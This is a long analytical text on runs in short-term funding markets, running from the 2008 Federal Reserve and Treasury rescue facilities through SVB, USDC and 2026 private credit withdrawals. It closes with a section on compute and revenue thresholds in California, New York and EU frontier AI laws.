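That same Monday the Primary Dealer Credit Facility began making overnight cash loans to dealers, and ten of them borrowed in its first week. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Turmoil*, firms outside the banking system had not been able to borrow directly from the Federal Reserve since the Great Depression. Staff could set up the facility in a weekend because the New York Fed already did repo trades with the same dealers. A later programme to revive the market for securities backed by car loans,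 student loans and other debts took more than three months to make its first loans because it dealt with investors the Federal Reserve did not know.

At first the new facility accepted only investment-grade collateral. On 14 September, the day before Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve Board agreed to accept anything that dealers could pledge in tri-party repo, including shares and low-rated bonds, so the Federal Reserve could now replace almost any tri-party lender that withdrew.

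A week later, when the Board let Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley become bank holding companies, it also agreed to lend to their broker-dealers in New York and London, and to those of Merrill Lynch. Their new status let Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley use the guarantee for bank debt that followed in October. Both firms had borrowed outside the regulatory perimeter for years before entering it during a run.

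On 16 September the Board also used Section 13(3) to authorise a credit line of up to $85 billion for an insurance company, American International Group (AIG). AIG had sold protection against defaults on mortgage-related securities, and the buyers were demanding collateral. Its insurance subsidiaries had also lent out securities and put the cash they received into mortgage bonds, and the borrowers now wanted that cash back. AIG owed as much as $72 billion under the credit line and repaid the last of it in January 2011.

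### Buying time for money market funds

Money market funds needed cash to pay departing investors without selling commercial paper at a loss. The law and the funds' own rules limited how much they could borrow, so the Federal Reserve lent to banks instead, through the Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility (AMLF).

Suppose a fund wanted to sell $100 million of asset-backed commercial paper. A bank could borrow the money from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, buy the paper the same day and pledge it as collateral. The loan cost less than the paper yielded, so the bank made a small profit when the paper matured. If the paper defaulted, the bank could hand it over and owe nothing more. The Federal Reserve in effect took on the risk of the conduits' paper, using banks as intermediaries.

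The AMLF did not help companies that needed to sell new paper. From 27 October the Commercial Paper Funding Facility bought three-month paper directly from companies and conduits, through a specially created company that the New York Fed financed. The facility was also meant to bring back private investors by reducing their fear that borrowers could not replace maturing paper. Another facility to buy bank certificates of deposit and other short-term debt from money market funds opened in November, but nobody used it.

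### How the Treasury guaranteed $3.2 trillion with $50 billion

The Treasury's guarantee addressed the investors' reason for leaving. If a participating fund's shares fell below $0.995 and its sponsor did not make up the loss, the fund had to close and sell its assets. The Treasury would then cover any shortfall so that investors received $1 a share. McNamara (2016), in *Temporary Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds*, gives the example of a $100 million fund that sells its assets for $90 million, in which case the Treasury pays the remaining $10 million. Officials called this "death insurance" because it protected investors but did not keep the fund open.

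The money would have come from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created in 1934. The Treasury had used it mostly to support the dollar and lend to foreign governments. The fund held about $50 billion, enough to cover an average loss of only 1.6% on the guaranteed assets. But many of those assets were government debt, and officials thought the problem was a shortage of cash that would cause few lasting losses.

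The terms in the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Temporary Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (2008) excluded any fund worth less than $0.995 a share on 19 September, so the Reserve Primary Fund could not join. Funds that joined paid a fee based on their share value on that date.

| Period | Fee if shares were worth $0.9975 or more | Fee if worth $0.995 to $0.9975 |
|---|---|---|
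| 19 September to 18 December 2008 | 0.010% | 0.015% |
| 19 December 2008 to 30 April 2009 | 0.015% | 0.022% |
| 1 May to 18 September 2009 | 0.015% | 0.023% |
| Whole year | 0.04% | 0.06% |

A sound fund with $10 billion of assets therefore paid $4 million for the year, out of profits that McNamara puts at roughly $10 million. The Treasury wanted almost every fund to join so that joining would not look like weakness. In the first three months, 1,486 funds joined, holding 93% of the industry's assets.

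The guarantee covered only what each investor held on 19 September. If an investor had $10 million in a fund on that date, adding $5 million later left the cover at $10 million, while withdrawing $4 million reduced it to $6 million. The Treasury had first planned to protect all shares, regardless of when investors bought them. Companies with uninsured bank deposits would then have had a good reason to move them into guaranteed funds, which might have started a run on the banks. McNamara credits FDIC officials with insisting on the cut-off. The Congressional Oversight Panel reports that the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association, also took credit for it.

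Bankers were angry before they knew these details. American Banker's *Money Fund Guarantee Plan Draws Sharp Rebuke* quotes the head of the American Bankers Association, who wrote that banks' ability to attract and keep deposits was "being compromised in a profound fashion". Camden Fine, who led a trade group for community banks, complained that his members had paid more than $50 billion in insurance premiums over the years while the funds had paid nothing. One small bank's president accepted the guarantee but wanted the funds to pay for it, as banks did for deposit insurance. The funds did end up paying for it, since the Treasury collected $1.2 billion in fees and never paid a claim. The Congressional Oversight Panel thinks the banks' protests were partly why Congress raised the deposit insurance limit that October.

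No fund made a claim on the guarantee, but the funds still had other help. Sponsors kept covering losses, since a claim would have closed the fund and damaged the sponsor's reputation. On 10 October the SEC let funds ignore market prices for some of their short-term paper when checking whether their shares were still worth $1. In January 2009 the Treasury bought $3.6 billion of securities at slightly above market value from another Reserve fund, which held government agency debt and was closing down. That fund had joined the guarantee, so the purchase probably prevented what would have been the first claim.

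### What stopped the withdrawals

The Treasury guarantee and the AMLF appeared on the same day, so we cannot tell from the fall in withdrawals that followed which of them worked. Investors may even have reacted before either existed. McNamara cites evidence from Baba and colleagues that withdrawals began to slow on 18 September, when people were already discussing a guarantee.

Duygan-Bump, Parkinson and colleagues (2010), in *How effective were the Federal Reserve emergency liquidity facilities*, separated the effect of the AMLF from that of the guarantee by comparing funds. Almost all funds could join the guarantee, but only those that held asset-backed commercial paper could raise cash through the AMLF. After the facility opened, withdrawals fell more at funds that held more of this paper. Yields on commercial paper that the AMLF accepted also fell relative to yields on similar paper that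 it did not accept. This is good evidence that the facility helped, but comparing funds cannot measure how much the guarantee calmed investors in all of them.

The guarantee also affected funds that had not yet joined, as described earlier, which suggests that it did more than protect individual funds. It removed the advantage of leaving first, much as deposit insurance does in the Diamond–Dybvig model. The AMLF gave funds cash to pay investors who left anyway. If the Cato Institute is right that contagion was not the problem, a narrower guarantee might have been enough, but officials would have had only days to choose which funds to protect.

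The commercial paper market kept shrinking into October despite both measures, and the facility that bought new paper opened only at the end of the month. Interest rates on commercial paper fell over the following months, but by then the government was also guaranteeing bank debt and putting capital into banks, so it is hard to credit any one programme with the fall.

### Guarantees for bank debt

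The higher limit on deposit insurance did little for large depositors and nothing for investors in a bank's bonds. On 14 October the FDIC offered unlimited insurance for business and other accounts that paid no interest. It also guaranteed new unsecured debt that banks and their parent companies sold. Several European governments had just guaranteed their own banks' debts, and the FDIC feared that American banks would lose funding to European ones.

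The guarantee covered debt with terms of more than 30 days and initially cost banks between 0.5% and 1% a year. On average, guaranteed debt paid 2.4% interest, while other debt from the same group of borrowers paid 3.9%, so most issuers saved money even after the fee. Between the guarantee's announcement and the end of 2008, eligible firms sold no unsecured senior debt without it. By September 2009 the FDIC had collected $9.6 billion in fees and expected to lose about $2 million.

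Six firms had sold almost 82% of the debt then outstanding. They included Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had become bank holding companies less than a month before the programme began, and General Electric Capital, the finance arm of an industrial company. The FDIC could cover General Electric Capital only because it was affiliated with an insured bank.

Loans and debt guarantees could not replace a bank's lost capital. The Treasury therefore invested $205 billion in 707 financial institutions, using money that Congress had approved on 3 October. In November the Treasury, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve guaranteed about $301 billion of assets at Citigroup, which had been a leading sponsor of commercial paper conduits.

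### Broad powers and narrow ones

The discount window and the FDIC's guarantee were available only to banks and firms connected with them. Section 13(3) was not limited to any type of institution, so the Board could use it for a dealer in March, an insurer in September and an industrial company's commercial paper in October. The law on the Exchange Stabilization Fund was nearly as flexible because it let the Treasury deal in "other instruments of credit and securities".

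Officials had to decide during a run whom to help, and nobody could be sure what they would do. They rescued Bear Stearns, let Lehman fail and lent to AIG a day later. Insured depositors do not face that uncertainty. The firms that relied on section 13(3) had also paid no premiums beforehand, and most had not been subject to the Federal Reserve's capital rules. Broad powers let the government respond to a run it had not foreseen, but they were a poor substitute for protection and supervision already in place.

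### Costs and doubtful authority

The government lost very little on these programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, loans under section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008, and the Federal Reserve earned more than $30 billion on them without a loss. But taxpayers would have borne the losses if the crisis had worsened, so this outcome does not prove that the loans and guarantees were cheap for them. The Treasury at first expected to lose $2.5 billion on its fund guarantee, according to the Yale Program on Financial Stability, and the Congressional Oversight Panel thought private guarantors would have charged more than the government did. GAO found that the Federal Reserve had never totalled its potential losses across all its emergency programmes in a severe downturn.

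The Panel worried more about moral hazard. Investors had earned extra interest by choosing prime funds over government funds, and the Treasury took over the risk when it became real. They might reasonably expect the Treasury to do so again. Closing any fund that made a claim gave sponsors, but not investors, a reason to be careful.

The legal basis of two of the guarantees was also weak. The law required the Treasury to use the Exchange Stabilization Fund in keeping with American obligations to promote stable exchange rates. The Treasury argued that the run on money market funds threatened the global financial system, so the guarantee served this purpose. The Panel replied that the same reasoning could justify many other domestic rescues. It believed that the Treasury had never before used the fund to support domestic firms or provide insurance, and said the Treasury had refused to share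 its full legal analysis. According to McNamara, officials used the fund because they did not expect Congress to act in time and saw no other money they could use. The FDIC relied on an exception for threats to the whole financial system, but the law containing it could be read as allowing help only for a single bank.

### The limits Congress set

Congress objected to the Treasury's guarantee within two weeks. The rescue law of 3 October 2008 let the guarantee continue but banned the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds again. The Treasury made its purchase from the second Reserve fund after this ban. It argued that the president's approval of the original guarantee covered the purchase, but the Panel was not convinced.

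The Dodd–Frank Act, the main reform law of 2010, restricted lending under section 13(3) to programmes that a broad group of borrowers can use. The Federal Reserve can still open a facility for all dealers or all sellers of commercial paper, but it can no longer lend to a single firm, as it did to Bear Stearns and AIG. It must also report on any new emergency loans and has promised written updates every 30 days. The act required the Board to write procedures for such lending, and GAO later urged the Board to set a timetable for finishing them.

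Congress also barred the FDIC from repeating its debt guarantee without congressional approval. It temporarily lifted this restriction and the one on the Exchange Stabilization Fund during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, although the Treasury did not guarantee money market funds again. The limits make it harder to count on a rescue, which should reduce moral hazard, but officials may have to wait for Congress in the next run. The Treasury thought that waiting was too risky in September 2008.

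## Reforms after 2008 and the runs that tested them

Regulators spent the decade after 2008 repairing the markets in which lenders had run. They made large banks hold more cash, changed how tri-party repo loans settled each day and twice rewrote the rules for money market funds. Congress also set up a council to look for dangers outside banks. Most of these changes addressed a specific failure of 2007 or 2008. In March 2020 investors ran on money market funds again, partly because of one of the new rules, and in March 2023 depositors ran on a bank that the Federal Reserve supervised.

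### What the reforms changed

Basel III, a set of international banking standards that regulators agreed from 2010 onwards, included two liquidity tests. The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. It sets the share of funding that a bank must assume each kind of lender will withdraw, such as 3% of its most stable insured household deposits and 40% of most uninsured company deposits. A bank with $100 billion of each would need $43 billion of liquid assets. The net stable funding ratio covers a one-year period and requires banks with more long-term assets to have more long-term funding.

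The coverage ratio corrected a fault in the SEC's old test for investment banks, which relied on repo lenders continuing to lend. Banks must now assume that lenders will refuse to renew repo against risky collateral. They may still assume that lenders will renew repo against Treasuries, although some lenders refused to do this for Bear Stearns in its last week.

In tri-party repo, the New York Fed pressed the clearing banks to stop returning every lender's cash each morning. By 2015 these banks were financing less than a tenth of the market during the day, down from nearly all of it. A clearing bank that had doubts about a dealer was therefore less likely to bring it down within hours. The change did little to prevent lenders from selling a failed dealer's bonds all at once.

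The Dodd–Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which includes the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC, the FDIC and other agencies. The council can put a nonbank firm under Federal Reserve supervision if the firm's failure could threaten the financial system. It used this power on General Electric Capital and three insurers, AIG, Prudential and MetLife. A court overturned MetLife's designation in 2016, and the council had released the other three firms by the end of 2018.

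Naming firms one at a time suits a company like AIG better than a market like asset-backed commercial paper, where hundreds of small vehicles can lose their funding together. In *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the economist Gustavo Pessoa argues that supervision still depends on each firm's legal category, while strain spreads through activities such as repo and margin calls. He wants regulators to be able to monitor those activities wherever they occur, without treating every fund as a bank.

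The SEC's 2010 rules required money market funds to keep more of their money in weekly liquid assets, meaning cash, Treasuries and other holdings they can turn into cash within five business days. The 2014 rules, which took effect in October 2016, made institutional prime funds let their share price move with the value of their assets. This reduced the gain from leaving at $1 before other investors did. The same rules let the board of any prime fund charge departing investors a fee, or stop withdrawals for a time (a "gate"), if weekly liquid assets fell below 30%.

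| Rule for institutional prime funds | 2010 | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum daily liquid assets | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Minimum weekly liquid assets | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Share price | Fixed at $1 | Floating | Floating |
| Gate | Only when closing the fund | Up to 10 business days if weekly liquid assets are below 30% | Only when closing the fund |
| Fee on withdrawals | None required | Up to 2% if weekly liquid assets are below 30% | Required when net withdrawals exceed 5% in a day, unless the cost to the fund is trivial |

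### The money market fund run of March 2020

When the coronavirus pandemic reached the United States, companies and investors rushed to raise cash. They withdrew about 30% of the money in publicly offered institutional prime funds, roughly $100 billion, in two weeks. Institutional prime funds took four weeks to lose the same share in 2008.

The 30% threshold gave investors a reason to withdraw before a fund could impose a gate. Suppose a fund has $100 million of assets, 40% of them weekly liquid assets, and pays all withdrawals out of these. It reaches the threshold once investors have withdrawn $14.3 million, because (40 − 14.3) / (100 − 14.3) is 30%. A fund that starts at 35% reaches it after withdrawals of only $7.1 million. The 2014 rules also made funds publish this percentage every day, so a company treasurer could see how close a fund was to the threshold and knew that other treasurers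 could see it too.

Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that during the crisis prime funds with fewer weekly liquid assets suffered heavier withdrawals, and concluded that the prospect of fees and gates had made the run worse. Investors might have worried about a fund short of liquid assets under any rules, so the comparison cannot completely isolate the effect of fees and gates. But managers behaved as though the 30% threshold mattered. Some sold longer-term paper into a falling market to stay above it, instead of using the liquid assets that the SEC had made them hold to meet withdrawals.

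No fund imposed a fee or a gate in March 2020. In the Diamond–Dybvig model, a limit on withdrawals calms depositors who can wait for their money. But a treasurer with wages to pay could not wait the ten business days a gate might last, so the possibility of a gate was a reason to withdraw before the fund imposed one.

The Federal Reserve ended the run much as it had in 2008. On 18 March it announced loans to banks that bought assets from money market funds, and it reopened its facilities for dealers and commercial paper. Li and co-authors credit the loans with stopping the withdrawals. Goldman Sachs and BNY Mellon also bought assets from their own funds, so sponsors were still supporting funds whose investors were supposed to bear the risk.

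In July 2023 the SEC removed the gates and stopped tying fees to the 30% threshold. The new mandatory fee charges investors for the cost of withdrawals on days when they are heavy, which is less frightening than losing access to the money. No run has yet tested whether that difference is enough to keep investors from rushing to withdraw.

The earlier reforms still made the 2020 run smaller. More than $1 trillion moved from prime funds to government funds in the year before the 2014 rules took effect, largely because investors disliked the floating price and the gates. As a result, withdrawals of roughly 30% came to about $100 billion in 2020, compared with $410 billion in 2008.

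### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had a charter, deposit insurance, federal examiners and access to the discount window. Its customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors, and about 94% of its deposits were uninsured because they exceeded the $250,000 limit. Its ten largest depositors held $13.3 billion.

The bank had put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds, which were almost certain to repay in full but lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, SVB's unrecorded losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital.

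Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day. SVB expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning of 10 March, for a total of about 85% of deposits in two days. California's regulator closed the bank before they could. In September 2008, Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion over about ten days before it failed. SVB's customers knew one another, shared investors and messaging groups, and could move millions of dollars from a phone.

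The liquidity coverage ratio did not apply to SVB because a 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's 2019 rules had eased requirements for banks of its size. The Federal Reserve later estimated that SVB would have fallen short of the full requirement by about 9% in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023. Meeting it would have helped, but enough cash to cover the loss of 40% of uninsured deposits in a month would not cover withdrawals of 85% of all deposits in two days. The discount window existed for such an emergency, but SVB had not tested its access in 2022 and could not move enough collateral there in time.

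In April 2023, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of SVB's failure. It blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable SVB had become as it grew and had acted too slowly on the problems they did find. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The review also blamed the 2019 rules and a change in supervisory policy that had made examiners more hesitant. Barr had taken office only in July 2022, so most of the decisions it criticized were his predecessors', but the evidence of slow supervision came from the Federal Reserve's own files. That evidence closely resembles what the SEC's Inspector General had found about the SEC's supervision of Bear Stearns.

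On 12 March the government promised to cover every deposit, including those above the insurance limit, at SVB and at Signature Bank, which failed that day. The Federal Reserve also began lending to banks for up to a year against the face value of their bonds, so they would not have to sell them at a loss. First Republic, another bank with many uninsured depositors, still failed on 1 May.

Many banks have since reduced their dependence on uninsured deposits, according to MNI's *Fed Sees 'Notable' Vulnerabilities In Financial Sector*. But banks still held $7.6 trillion of them at the end of 2025, according to *4. Funding Risks*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's May 2026 stability report. Some regional banks now use reciprocal deposits, in which banks divide a customer's large deposit among themselves so that insurance covers all of it. These deposits cost the bank more, however, and customers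 may withdraw them quickly in a crisis.

### Stablecoins and the run on USDC

SVB's failure also set off a run on USDC, a stablecoin. Stablecoins are digital tokens that the issuer backs with reserves and promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually $1. Late on Friday 10 March, USDC's issuer, Circle, announced that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was at SVB. By Saturday USDC was trading at about 87 cents.

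If Circle had lost its entire deposit at SVB, about 92 cents would still have backed each token, but the price fell below that. Banks were closed for the weekend and Circle could not redeem tokens for dollars, so holders who wanted to leave at once had to accept whatever other traders offered. Some may also have feared for Circle's money at other banks. The government then guaranteed SVB's deposits, which also protected holders of the token, even though it was outside the banking system. The price returned to about $1 on Monday.

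The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers of payment stablecoins in the United States to back every dollar of tokens with a dollar of cash, bank deposits, short-term Treasuries or similar assets. Issuers must publish the make-up of their reserves each month and redeem tokens promptly. If an issuer fails, token holders have priority over its other creditors. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, and regulators were still writing the detailed rules in May 2026.

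The act does not insure stablecoin holders, give issuers a right to borrow from the Federal Reserve, or guarantee the price at which traders sell tokens to each other. Reserves may still include bank deposits above the insurance limit, the same kind of asset that caused the run on USDC, although regulators can limit how much an issuer keeps at one bank. Narrow, safe reserves remove much of the reason to run, but a holder who doubts them still gains by redeeming first. Stablecoins were worth about $320 billion in May 2026. Two issuers accounted for most of that, and people used stablecoins mainly to trade other crypto-assets.

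### Where the reforms held and where lending moved

Large banks met heavy demand for credit in March 2020 without suffering runs, though the Federal Reserve was supporting markets at the time. Securities dealers' leverage, which had been dangerously high in 2008, was still close to its lowest level on record in late 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *November 2025 Financial Stability Report Overview* (2025). Prime funds' share of the money in American money market funds fell from about 61% just before the 2008 run to about 16% at the end of 2025. Institutional prime funds, which suffered most in both runs, now account for 3%.

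Part of this improvement reflects risk that has moved elsewhere. The Federal Reserve counts $2.2 trillion in other cash-management vehicles, such as dollar funds based abroad. It estimates that between $1 trillion and $2 trillion of this is in portfolios much like those of prime funds, but gaps in the data prevent a closer estimate. Hedge funds have also borrowed more. 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report, says that their leverage is at its highest level since records began in 2013, with much of it concentrated in a few funds.

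The clearest migration has been in lending to companies. In private credit, a fund or other nonbank lender negotiates a loan directly with the borrower and usually keeps it. Private credit funds grew from under $10 billion in the early 2000s to more than $1 trillion in 2024, according to NBER's *Banks vs. Private Credit Funds*. *Private Credit Markets Theory, Evidence, and Emerging Frontiers* (2026), a research survey, discusses whether these lenders grew because they lend more effectively or because of regulatory arbitrage, which moves risk to less regulated balance sheets. It cites Chernenko and co-authors, who attributed two-thirds of nonbank lending to a sample of mid-sized companies to bank regulation that discouraged loans to unprofitable and heavily indebted borrowers.

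That does not make the shift a mistake. A risky loan is less dangerous in a fund whose investors have committed their money for ten years than in a bank whose depositors can withdraw theirs tomorrow. The danger depends on how soon the new lender has promised to let its investors withdraw.

### Private credit withdrawals in 2026

In *U.S. Private Credit Vehicles*, a Federal Reserve note published on 9 November, Stefanescu (2026) used new national accounts data to measure the private credit industry. American private credit vehicles held about $1.9 trillion of assets at the end of 2025, up from roughly $240 billion in 2012 (EconoTimes, *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says*, 2026). Private debt funds held $940 billion of this, and their investors generally cannot withdraw money before the fund closes.

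The recent trouble has been in semi-liquid funds, which sell shares to individuals and usually let them withdraw once a quarter. Most are business development companies, which lend to mid-sized firms. They typically plan to buy back no more than 5% of their shares each quarter. Others are interval funds, which must allow withdrawals of at least 5% of their shares. Together these funds had $241 billion of net assets, about a fifth of the total for private credit vehicles.

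Investors became nervous in the second half of 2025, after several large borrowers defaulted. They also worried that AI would damage software companies, the industry's largest group of borrowers. The Federal Reserve found that withdrawals accepted by the 14 largest business development companies of this type exceeded new money for the first time in the first quarter of 2026. *Semi-Liquid Private Credit Hits the Redemption Wall*, from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, dates this to the second quarter, citing research at the Wharton business school on 52 funds, and reports $10.7 billion of unmet requests. The dates may differ because the two counts cover different groups of funds.

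| Share of the fund that investors asked to withdraw, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackstone's private credit fund | 10% | – | About 9% |
| Blue Owl Credit Income | 18.8% | 16.8% | – |
| Blue Owl Technology Income | 38.1% | 39% | – |
| Goldman Sachs's GS Credit | 3.2% | 2% | – |

Investors in Blackstone's private credit fund asked to redeem about $3.7 billion in the fourth quarter, 13% less than in the third, and the fund will pay about 55% of that. Requests at Blue Owl's two funds fell from $5.4 billion in the first quarter to $4.2 billion in the third. Blackstone's second-quarter figure is from Kilgour's *Private credit is making big promises but can it keep them?* (2026), and its fourth-quarter figure is from a Chinese news report, 金融界's *黑石私募信贷基金第四季度回购申请预估37亿美元 环比降13%* (2026). The rest are from KSL's *Private credit roundup*.

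Many of these requests were repeats. Blue Owl said that most of its third-quarter requests came from investors asking again for money they had failed to get earlier, and Blackstone said the same of a considerable part of its own. The totals therefore exaggerate how many investors newly decided to leave, but they also show that those who wanted to leave mostly haven't changed their minds. At 5% a quarter, a fund facing requests for 39% of its shares would need about two years to pay everyone.

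### How a cap can slow a run and prompt one

ICI, the trade association for American funds, argues in *Private Credit Funds Are Working Precisely As Designed To* that a quarterly cap on withdrawals gives a fund time to collect loan repayments and spares it from selling everything at once. When requests exceed the cap, the fund pays each investor the same proportion of their request, so nobody gains by asking earlier in the quarter.

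But ICI also accepts that investors who expect the cap may ask for more than they want. Suppose investors want to withdraw 10% of a fund that pays out 5%. Someone who asks for $50,000 receives $25,000. If everyone else doubles their request, the fund pays only a quarter of each, and an investor who asks for only the $50,000 she wants gets $12,500. She would have to ask for $100,000 to receive $25,000. The fund still pays out 5%, but it now reports requests for 20% of its shares, which may alarm investors who had been content to stay.

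Even when a fund treats investors equally within a quarter, they still have a reason to leave in an earlier quarter. *The Fragility of Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds* (Fang, Goldstein and Zeng, 2026) found that cash and ordinary loan repayments cannot fund repeated withdrawals of 5%, and that new money dries up just when withdrawals rise. Funds then sell loans, borrow or delay payment, and the remaining investors bear the cost.

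Suppose a fund has 100 shares, each worth $1, and can sell its loans for only 90 cents on the dollar. To redeem $5 of shares each quarter for a year, it must sell loans valued at about $22.20. That leaves about $77.80 for the remaining 80 shares, or 97 cents each, even though no borrower has defaulted. If the fund keeps valuing its loans at the full dollar, investors who leave in the second year take out more than their share, as early leavers did at the Reserve Primary Fund. Fang and colleagues identify such inflated valuations as one cause of the 2026 withdrawals.

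Borrowing avoids the forced sale but makes the fund riskier. A fund with $100 million of loans and $50 million of debt has $50 million of equity. If it borrows another $10 million to pay departing investors, its debt rises to $60 million and its equity falls to $40 million. A 10% fall in the value of its loans then costs the remaining investors 25% of their money instead of 20%.

The Federal Reserve reached a more reassuring view in May, partly because it counted borrowing as a source of safety. It calculated that the ten largest business development companies of this type had enough cash and bank credit to cover at least three quarters of net withdrawals at the 5% limit. Fang and colleagues asked who pays when a fund uses that credit, a cost that can give investors a reason to leave even when the fund has plenty of cash.

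### How far trouble could spread

The Federal Reserve called the risks to financial stability from these withdrawals "limited and manageable". Governor Lisa Cook said on 1 October that private credit did not seem to be adding risk to the financial system for now, though officials needed more information about an opaque market (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). In November funds were still capping withdrawals and losing more money than they took in.

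The amounts support Cook's view. If every semi-liquid fund paid out 5% in a quarter, the total would be about $12 billion, a small fraction of withdrawals from institutional prime funds in 2008. Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2026) likewise conclude in *Private Credit, Balance Sheets and Financial Stability* that private credit funds do not currently have the kind of balance sheet that made banks fragile. Business development companies average about $1 of debt for each dollar of equity, and private debt funds about 25 cents, far below the leverage of Bear Stearns.

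Losses could still reach banks and insurers. Banks lend to the vehicles that make private credit loans rather than making the loans themselves (Federal Reserve, 2026). Insurers reportedly have 8% of their assets in private credit (Congressional Research Service, *Private Credit Funds Redemption Restrictions*). A fund that cannot sell its loans will draw on its bank credit lines, and several funds may do so in the same quarter. The banks that backed commercial paper conduits had a similar problem in August 2007.

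## What AI rules attach to and what can fall outside them

Laws on advanced AI, like banking laws, have a regulatory perimeter. Whether a rule applies can depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model, the developer's revenue, whether it has released the model, and sometimes whether its own staff use the model.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it will comply. *Internal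 Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) treats the act and the code as one framework.

### What triggers each duty

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the original training and any later training by the developer, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by training in stages. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

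The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) uses the same definitions. An earlier version covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The EU act has a lower threshold and no revenue test. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

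| Duty | Applies to | Training compute | Revenue | Release or internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (California, New York) | Developer | At least one model above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million | Not needed, but the framework must cover both |
| Register and pay a share of the regulator's costs (New York) | Developer | At least one model above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million | Developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state |
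| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments (California, New York) | Developer, about its frontier models | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million | Internal use |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk (California, New York) | Developer, about its frontier models | Above 10²⁶ | None | Neither |
| Publish a basic transparency report (California, New York) | Each model | Above 10²⁶ | None | Release |
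| Add risk assessments to that report (California, New York) | Each model | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million | Release |
| Report critical safety incidents (California, New York) | Each model | Above 10²⁶ | None | Either |
| Document the model (EU) | Each model | Any general-purpose model | None | Release, and probably the developer's own use |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (EU) | Each model | Presumed above 10²⁵ | None | Release, and probably the developer's own use |

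In California and New York, training a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations makes a company a frontier developer, but most of the resulting duties concern only its frontier models. Suppose a company with $2 billion of revenue trains Model A with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and then a more capable Model B with 6 × 10²⁵. The company must publish a safety framework because of Model A, but the framework need not cover Model B. The company can release Model B without a transparency report and use it internally without giving the state an assessment of the risks. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models, and New York's act has no equivalent clause.

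The revenue test leaves another gap. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and keep it for its own research. It would not owe either state a safety framework or an account of internal risks, and it would not have to publish a transparency report because it had released nothing. It would still have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause that the New York State Legislature adopted covers only large frontier developers.

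### Capable models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its strongest models were on the unregulated side of this line. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation involved, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

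The figure seems comparable with the legal one. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The state laws also count that stage.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶. If they did, Anthropic must publish a framework and report on its internal use of those models. Transparency and incident reports are required model by model, so they do not cover models below the threshold, and the framework and internal-use summaries need not mention those models either. Anthropic may disclose just as much about them anyway, but neither state requires it to.

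More models are likely to end up in this position, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates this improvement at about sixfold a year. If that continues, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations will take 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ operations t years later.

| Time since the 10²⁶ model | Operations needed to match it |
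|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
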